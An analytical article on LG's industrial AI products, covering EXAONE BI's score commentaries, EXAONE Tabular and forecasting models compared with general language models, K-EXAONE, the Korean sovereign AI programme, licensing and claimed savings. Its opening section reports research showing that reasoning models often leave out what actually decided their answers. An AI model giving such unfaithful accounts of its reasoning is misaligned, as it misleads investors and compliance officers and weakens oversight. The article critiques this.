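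An explanation can be wrong in two ways. It may contain a false statement, such as an invented profit figure, or it may be entirely true and still not describe what produced the score. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it describes what produced the score. Suppose the commentary attributes a company's score of 70 to strong earnings, and the earnings were strong. If the system would have given the company 69 without them, the commentary is accurate but not faithful.

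Language models often give unfaithful explanations. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested this by giving models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint at the answer. When the models switched to the hinted answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Both are older models, but the experiment shows that fluent step-by-step reasoning can leave out what decided the answer.

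The risk is greater in EXAONE BI if one part of the system calculates the score and another describes it. Zawya, which carried the launch announcement, calls the commentary an explanation generated by an LG language model. If a numerical model made the forecast, the language model has no access to that model's internal calculations. It can use only the other agents' output and 20,000 documents, which will nearly always contain some support for either a high or a low score.

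LG uses software to check that every commentary contains enough information, invents no facts, shows a correct understanding of the company and uses suitable evidence. The software rewrites any text that fails. These checks deal with false statements, so they would not catch the unfaithful commentary about strong earnings, which is informative, correct and well supported. Repeated rewriting may even favour persuasive text, since the software rewrites each commentary until it passes. Some errors will also get through. If 1% of commentaries still contained a mistake, that would be 80 a day.

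LG could test faithfulness by removing one kind of information at a time and running the system again. The table shows possible results for an imaginary company whose commentary attributes the forecast to its earnings.

| Information given to the system | Score |
|---|---|
| Everything | 70 |
| Everything except the earnings report | 69 |
| Everything except the news | 72 |
| Everything except recent share prices | 53 |

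Here the recent rise in the share price accounts for nearly all of the score, and a faithful commentary would begin with it. The test is not perfect, because the system could recover some of the missing earnings information from news articles. But it would show whether the commentaries usually name the right kind of cause. LG and Koscom have promised to keep evaluating the evidence behind the scores and the quality of the commentaries. They have not said they will run a test like this one, and LG has published no results from one.

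An unfaithful commentary may do little harm to a professional investor who feeds 5,000 scores into a larger model. It matters more for two other uses. LSEG suggests that firms can use the explanations to validate investment decisions and strengthen compliance, but a compliance officer who relies on the commentary may record the wrong reason for a trade. On Kiwoom's platform, retail investors would see a score next to a few clear sentences about a company they know. LG AI Research says that a bare score of 92 might not inspire confidence, and that the reasoning lets users trust the outlook "with far greater conviction". If the sentences do not describe what drove the score, they will raise investors' confidence without giving them better grounds for it.

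## Specialised against general-purpose models, and how LG sells its systems

LG argues that general-purpose models give good answers but fail on factory data, which has hundreds of variables and rare exceptions. Recent research supports much of this claim, at least for language models working without tools. According to Jo's account of Lim Woo-hyung's keynote, LG also claims that access to the operations of its affiliates and partners gives it an advantage over developers without such data or experience. That claim is hard to reconcile with how LG trained EXAONE Tabular.

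### Language models and wide tables

*Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* (Garnelo and Czarnecki, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, on the kind of task EXAONE Tabular does. Each prompt contained all the labelled rows and the rows to predict, and Claude had to answer in a single response without running code. On 11 small datasets, it did clearly worse than simple methods that are decades old.

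The researchers had started with 19 datasets, but Claude had already learned some of them during training. To find out which, they removed every row of one class from the prompt. A method that learns only from the prompt cannot predict a class that is absent from it, yet Claude labelled rows of the missing class almost perfectly in two famous datasets.

The main cause of failure was the number of columns. Garnelo and Czarnecki replaced each table's columns with random mixtures of them, and varied the number of mixtures. As the tables got wider, eight older methods held steady or improved, but Claude got worse. From about 16 columns, it was usually no better than always guessing the most common class. It could still find and copy one column among as many as 60, so it could read the table, but it could not combine many columns into a prediction.

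This fits Lim's point about variables, since even the camera line in the earlier examples records dozens of values. Random mixtures are a harsh test, because a language model can't connect a blend of glue temperature and press pressure with what it knows about glue. But Claude also did badly on the original columns. Garnelo works for Fundamental, which develops a specialised table model called Nexus, and she and Czarnecki wrote its white paper, so they had an interest in the result. Newer language models may do better. LG's model also has trouble with hundreds of variables, because its classifier reads at most 100 columns and drops the rest.

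There is less evidence on rare exceptions, and some of it favours language models. In *The Illusion of Replacement*, Rezaee (2026) reviewed 186 papers on whether language models can replace specialised ones. He found that, on tables, language models have their clearest advantage when there are only a handful of labelled examples, because they can draw on general knowledge, but boosted trees overtake them as examples accumulate. If a glue fault had occurred only three times, a language model might draw on the general knowledge that bubbles in glue often mean trapped moisture, while Tabular would have only three rows to work from.

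### Forecasting with and without context

Time series forecasting shows a similar split. *GIFT-Eval-CTX* (2026) compares language models with dedicated forecasting models in two conditions. When given only past values, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 both did worse overall than every dedicated model. The two language models beat the naive forecast over short periods but not over longer ones.

In the other condition, the language models also received structured information about influences on the series, such as a cake shop's promotion starting on Friday. With that information, GPT-5.6 Sol's error fell by 40.7% and Claude's by 29.6%, making them as accurate as the dedicated models or more accurate. The improvement was largest for short forecasts.

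Part of that gain comes from extra information, since the dedicated models scored 0.780 to 0.795 (lower is better) using past values alone. Rezaee found the same problem in other fields, where a language model seemed to match a specialised one but was given facts that the specialised one was not. Even so, a forecaster that can use such information is useful, because a demand planner at LG Electronics knows about next month's promotion.

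Adding a language model to a forecasting system does not guarantee this benefit. Rezaee describes an experiment in which Tan and colleagues removed the language model from three well-known forecasting systems built around one. Across 13 datasets, the versions without it were more accurate in most comparisons and took as little as a thousandth of the time to train and run.

### General models that use tools

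An engineer who wanted predictions from a factory's records would usually have an AI agent write and run a program rather than paste the records into a chat window, which changes the comparison between specialised and general-purpose models. In *TML-bench*, Pinchuk (2026) entered agents built on ten openly available language models in four past competitions from Kaggle, a website for prediction contests, and gave them 4, 10 or 20 minutes. He found that such agents can quickly produce strong prediction programs, and that their average performance improved with more time.

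Agents can also improve specialised models. In *Agentic Search Spaces for Tabular Machine Learning* (2026), a researcher splits a model into modules, an agent writes alternative versions of each, and an ordinary search program finds the best combination for each dataset. This raised the TabArena scores of four out of five model families, by up to 125 points. With a 125-point gain, the improved model would beat the original about 67% of the time.

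Rezaee calls this orchestration. The language model chooses and directs the specialised model, which still does the calculation. He found growing evidence that language models are good at orchestration, but no evidence that they can replace specialised models in general. He wrote the review alone, so nobody else checked every decision about which papers to include, but the experiments on tables and time series support the same conclusion.

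LG is therefore right that a language model alone predicts poorly from wide tables. But LG's main competitor is an agent that can train a boosted tree or run any of the foundation models that rank near EXAONE Tabular, and none of these studies compares such an agent with LG's systems on factory data. LG itself also combines specialised and general-purpose models. Omni-Inspect's labeller is a vision-language model, and EXAONE BI combines a forecasting model with agents that read the news.

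### What LG's factories contribute

LG trained EXAONE Tabular, its main model for factory data, only on invented tables, so the model's TabArena rank does not come directly from LG's access to factories or the records of LG Innotek and other affiliates. Google used the same approach without LG's factories, and its TabFM scored slightly higher overall. LG also trained EXAONE Forecast on simulated data.

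LG's best reply is that a factory needs more than a model with a high benchmark rank. People who work with production lines know which problems are expensive. At LG Innotek, for example, engineers had to wait two weeks for data after a process change, a problem that a laboratory working only with public datasets would have had little reason to look for. LG can also test a model by replaying years of real process changes. At Daesan, where planners at first made little use of the AI scheduler, LG learned something about deployment that it could not have learned from a dataset.

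Factory data matters more directly for Omni-Inspect, whose labelling model trains on photographs of real defects with written explanations. A competitor without factories would struggle to collect these. LG could also fine-tune Tabular, meaning train it a little further, on its affiliates' records. It could then test the argument directly by running both versions at a factory outside the group and publishing their errors. If the fine-tuned version did better only at LG's own plants, the advantage would be of little use to outside customers.

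황 reports that Hwayoung Lee of LG AI Research hopes for a virtuous circle in which other Korean companies use LG's technology and the industrial knowledge gained improves the AI. This conflicts to some extent with LG's plan to install its systems on customers' own servers to keep their data in-house. LG could still learn which problems customers have and where the model fails, but it would need their permission to train on their records.

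### Cost and speed

George Cameron of Artificial Analysis told the Talk Concert that the underlying model's performance still matters most, even when companies use agents. According to Nam, he added that cost, speed and flexibility become more important as companies move from experiments to large-scale use. His firm earns its money by comparing models, but the point about cost is easy to check for factory data.

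Garnelo and Czarnecki estimate that each value in a table takes about eight tokens (the units of text that a language model reads) and that Claude Opus 4.6 costs $5 per million tokens. If the camera factory sends 1,500 tested cameras and 500 untested ones in each prompt, with 50 readings per camera, each prompt uses 800,000 tokens and costs $4. A line making 1,000 cameras an hour needs two prompts an hour, which cost about $70,000 a year before any discount for reusing the same examples. At the speeds on LG AI Research's model card, EXAONE Tabular would need roughly ten seconds of a graphics processor's time each hour for the same work.

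A table with 100,000 rows and 20 columns would not fit in a prompt, because it would take about 16 million tokens and Claude's limit was one million. An agent that writes a prediction program once avoids most of these costs. The saving is therefore mainly a reason to prefer a small specialised model to a language model that reads every row, and it does not favour LG's small model over someone else's.

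### LG's own general-purpose models

LG says it would rather build AI that does real work efficiently than compete to be first to build the smartest general model. It has still built some of the largest general models in South Korea.

| Model | Date | Description |
|---|---|---|
| K-EXAONE | January 2026 | Language model with 236 billion parameters |
| EXAONE 4.5 | April 2026 | Vision-language model that reasons over images, documents and text |
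| K-EXAONE 2.0 | 31 July 2026 | Language model with 750 billion parameters |
| K-EXAONE 2.5 | 9 November 2026 | K-EXAONE 2.0 with further training |
| K-EXAONE 3.0 | Planned for January 2027 | Meant to match the world's leading models |

LG AI Research reports that EXAONE 4.5 scored higher on average than GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 across 13 benchmarks. Neither rival was its maker's strongest model. The South Korean interior ministry has chosen EXAONE 4.5 for a system that will analyse more than 39,000 public safety reports a day. The Ministry of Food and Drug Safety is using it to help review new drugs.

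K-EXAONE 2.0 has more than three times as many parameters as its predecessor, but its average score over 24 benchmarks rose only from 63.3 to 70.1. LG reported good results on long documents, including a score of 94.4 on one test, compared with 71.5 for the Chinese model GLM-5.1. On a test of using tools for banking tasks, K-EXAONE 2.0 scored 14.2 and GLM-5.1 scored 11.5, both of which are low.

Lim acknowledged that the improvement might look modest. In *'K-엑사원' 독파모 3차수 진출…LG "글로벌 프런티어 AI 도전*, 박 (2026) quotes him calling the larger size a necessary strategic choice, because small models alone could not close the gap with the big technology companies. At the Talk Concert a month later, Kim Yu-cheol, the institute's head of strategy, said K-EXAONE 2.0 could handle various jobs in industry but still trailed those companies' models in some respects (김).

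LG then released an improved version, K-EXAONE 2.5, which scored 59.2 on SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering, against 58.4 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. It scored 78.0 on a web-browsing test, one point behind GLM 5.3. LG made these measurements itself (황, 2026, *LG AI연구원, 'K-엑사원 2.5' 무료 개방⋯8주 만에 성능 70% 향상*). LG also said that the model's combined score on 24 measures had risen by more than 70% in eight weeks. A 70% increase on K-EXAONE 2.0's published average would give 119 on a 100-point scale, so LG presumably used different tests or combined them differently.

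### The government programme

The K-EXAONE models are part of the Sovereign AI Foundation Model Project, which the Ministry of Science and ICT launched in 2025 to produce Korean models that can rival American and Chinese ones. The project began with five teams and eliminates some in each round. It eliminated Naver Cloud and NC AI in January 2026, and the start-up Motif Technologies then joined.

On 18 August the ministry announced that the teams led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage had passed the second round. It eliminated Motif, even though Motif 3 scored 47 on Artificial Analysis's general index, the highest of any model from outside the United States and China, according to *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (Lee, 2026). K-EXAONE 2.0 must therefore have scored lower on that index.

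The ministry gave 40 points for benchmarks, 35 for experts' assessments and 25 for users' evaluations. The gap between the best and worst teams was 4 points on benchmarks and 5 on users' evaluations, so a poor user score could erase a team's whole benchmark lead. The ministry said Motif was weaker on usability and praised LG's model for reliability and risk management. It did not publish the rankings.

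The government planned to provide the teams with about 1,000 of Nvidia's B200 processors in the second half of 2026, up from about 768 in the first half. As of August, it had not decided how to score the third round or whether the project would continue afterwards.

LG wants K-EXAONE 3.0 to become an expert AI for complex problems in manufacturing, finance and science, according to 장. Kim said the institute would improve the model's ability to carry out long tasks and to choose and call outside tools, which orchestration requires. A K-EXAONE agent could, for example, detect a change on the camera line, get new predictions from Tabular and explain them to an engineer. LG has not published a design for this, but it would make spending on a general model easier to reconcile with the argument for specialised ones.

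### Selling outside the group

LG plans to sell systems that have proved effective at its affiliates to companies in other industries, including drug makers, hospitals and energy companies. It will start with EXAONE Tabular. LG will sell some products itself and others through LG CNS, the group's IT services company, and LG Uplus, its telecoms operator.

In South Korea, LG CNS and similar firms will install the systems mainly on customers' premises. This suits Tabular, whose 21 million parameters take up about 42 megabytes at two bytes each, plus working memory for the customer's table. K-EXAONE 2.0 would need 1.5 terabytes at the same precision, and therefore many expensive processors. Customers abroad will use Tabular through a cloud service, which LG was still negotiating with cloud companies in September. These customers would have to send their production records out of the factory,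 which some manufacturers will refuse to do.

Asked about Samsung Electronics, Hwayoung Lee said LG would certainly supply the system if Samsung wanted it. The two companies were not in talks. Samsung would be a demanding customer, because its component business competes with LG Innotek in camera modules and is unlikely to want a rival group to see its defect rates. Installing the system on Samsung's own premises would reduce that concern.

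Lee also said outside demand for Tabular was very high. LG has not published a revenue target for its industrial AI.

### Two opposite licences

LG released K-EXAONE 2.0 under Apache 2.0, a standard open licence that lets anyone use, change and sell the model. LG also allows commercial use of the software that accompanies Tabular, but it restricts the weights, which contain everything the model learned, to non-commercial research and education. A manufacturer that wanted to use Tabular to predict defects on a working line would need a separate agreement with LG.

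LG gives away a model with 750 billion parameters but restricts Tabular, which has 21 million. This is probably because LG expects to earn money from Tabular, while the government programme exists partly to spread Korean models widely. The restriction also makes sense because Tabular is so cheap to run that a company with the weights and a commercial licence would need little else from LG.

Tabular is harder to sell than an openly licensed competitor in one respect: an engineer can try the competitor on her own production data immediately, but would probably have to ask LG before doing the same with Tabular. The model's page has shown about 154,000 downloads in a month. This suggests wide interest, though the figure doesn't measure sales and may include repeated downloads by automated systems.

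### Checking the claimed savings

Lee told reporters that LG's projects save tens of billions of won each, which is the company's strongest sales argument. 김, covering the same event, writes that some projects reached that scale, and counts higher profits as well as lower costs. That version is easier to believe, but both rely on LG's own claims, since it has not published the accounts of any project.

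To check such a figure, an outsider would need to know what the affiliate would have spent without the AI. Suppose a battery maker spends 1 trillion won on metals one year. The next year prices fall by 10%, and it uses AI forecasts to buy the same amount for 920 billion won. That is 80 billion won less than the year before, but if it had bought equal amounts every month, as it used to, it would have spent only 900 billion. It therefore spent 20 billion won more by using the forecasts.

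In a factory, LG could use the AI on some lines and compare them with similar lines that don't use it. The published figure should also cover a stated period and subtract the cost of the project, including the engineers' time. Affiliates have little reason to dispute a sister company's figures in public. Figures from a contract with an outside customer would be more convincing if the fee depended on the measured saving, because the customer would then have a strong reason to dispute them.

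### Customers since September

As of early December, LG does not appear to have named any manufacturer outside LG Group as a buyer of EXAONE Tabular or Omni-Inspect. Its November agreement with the chemistry institute KRICT is for joint research. Developers, companies and research institutes can use K-EXAONE 2.5 for free through an online service.

LG is also trying to sell another specialised system, EXAONE Nexus, which checks AI training data for copyright, licensing and privacy problems. It is unrelated to Fundamental's model of the same name. 황 reported on 4 November that LG already uses it on all its own models and plans to supply it to global technology companies and law firms. LG has not named a buyer. It says the system is 45 times as fast as legal experts and 26% more accurate, at about a thousandth of the cost.
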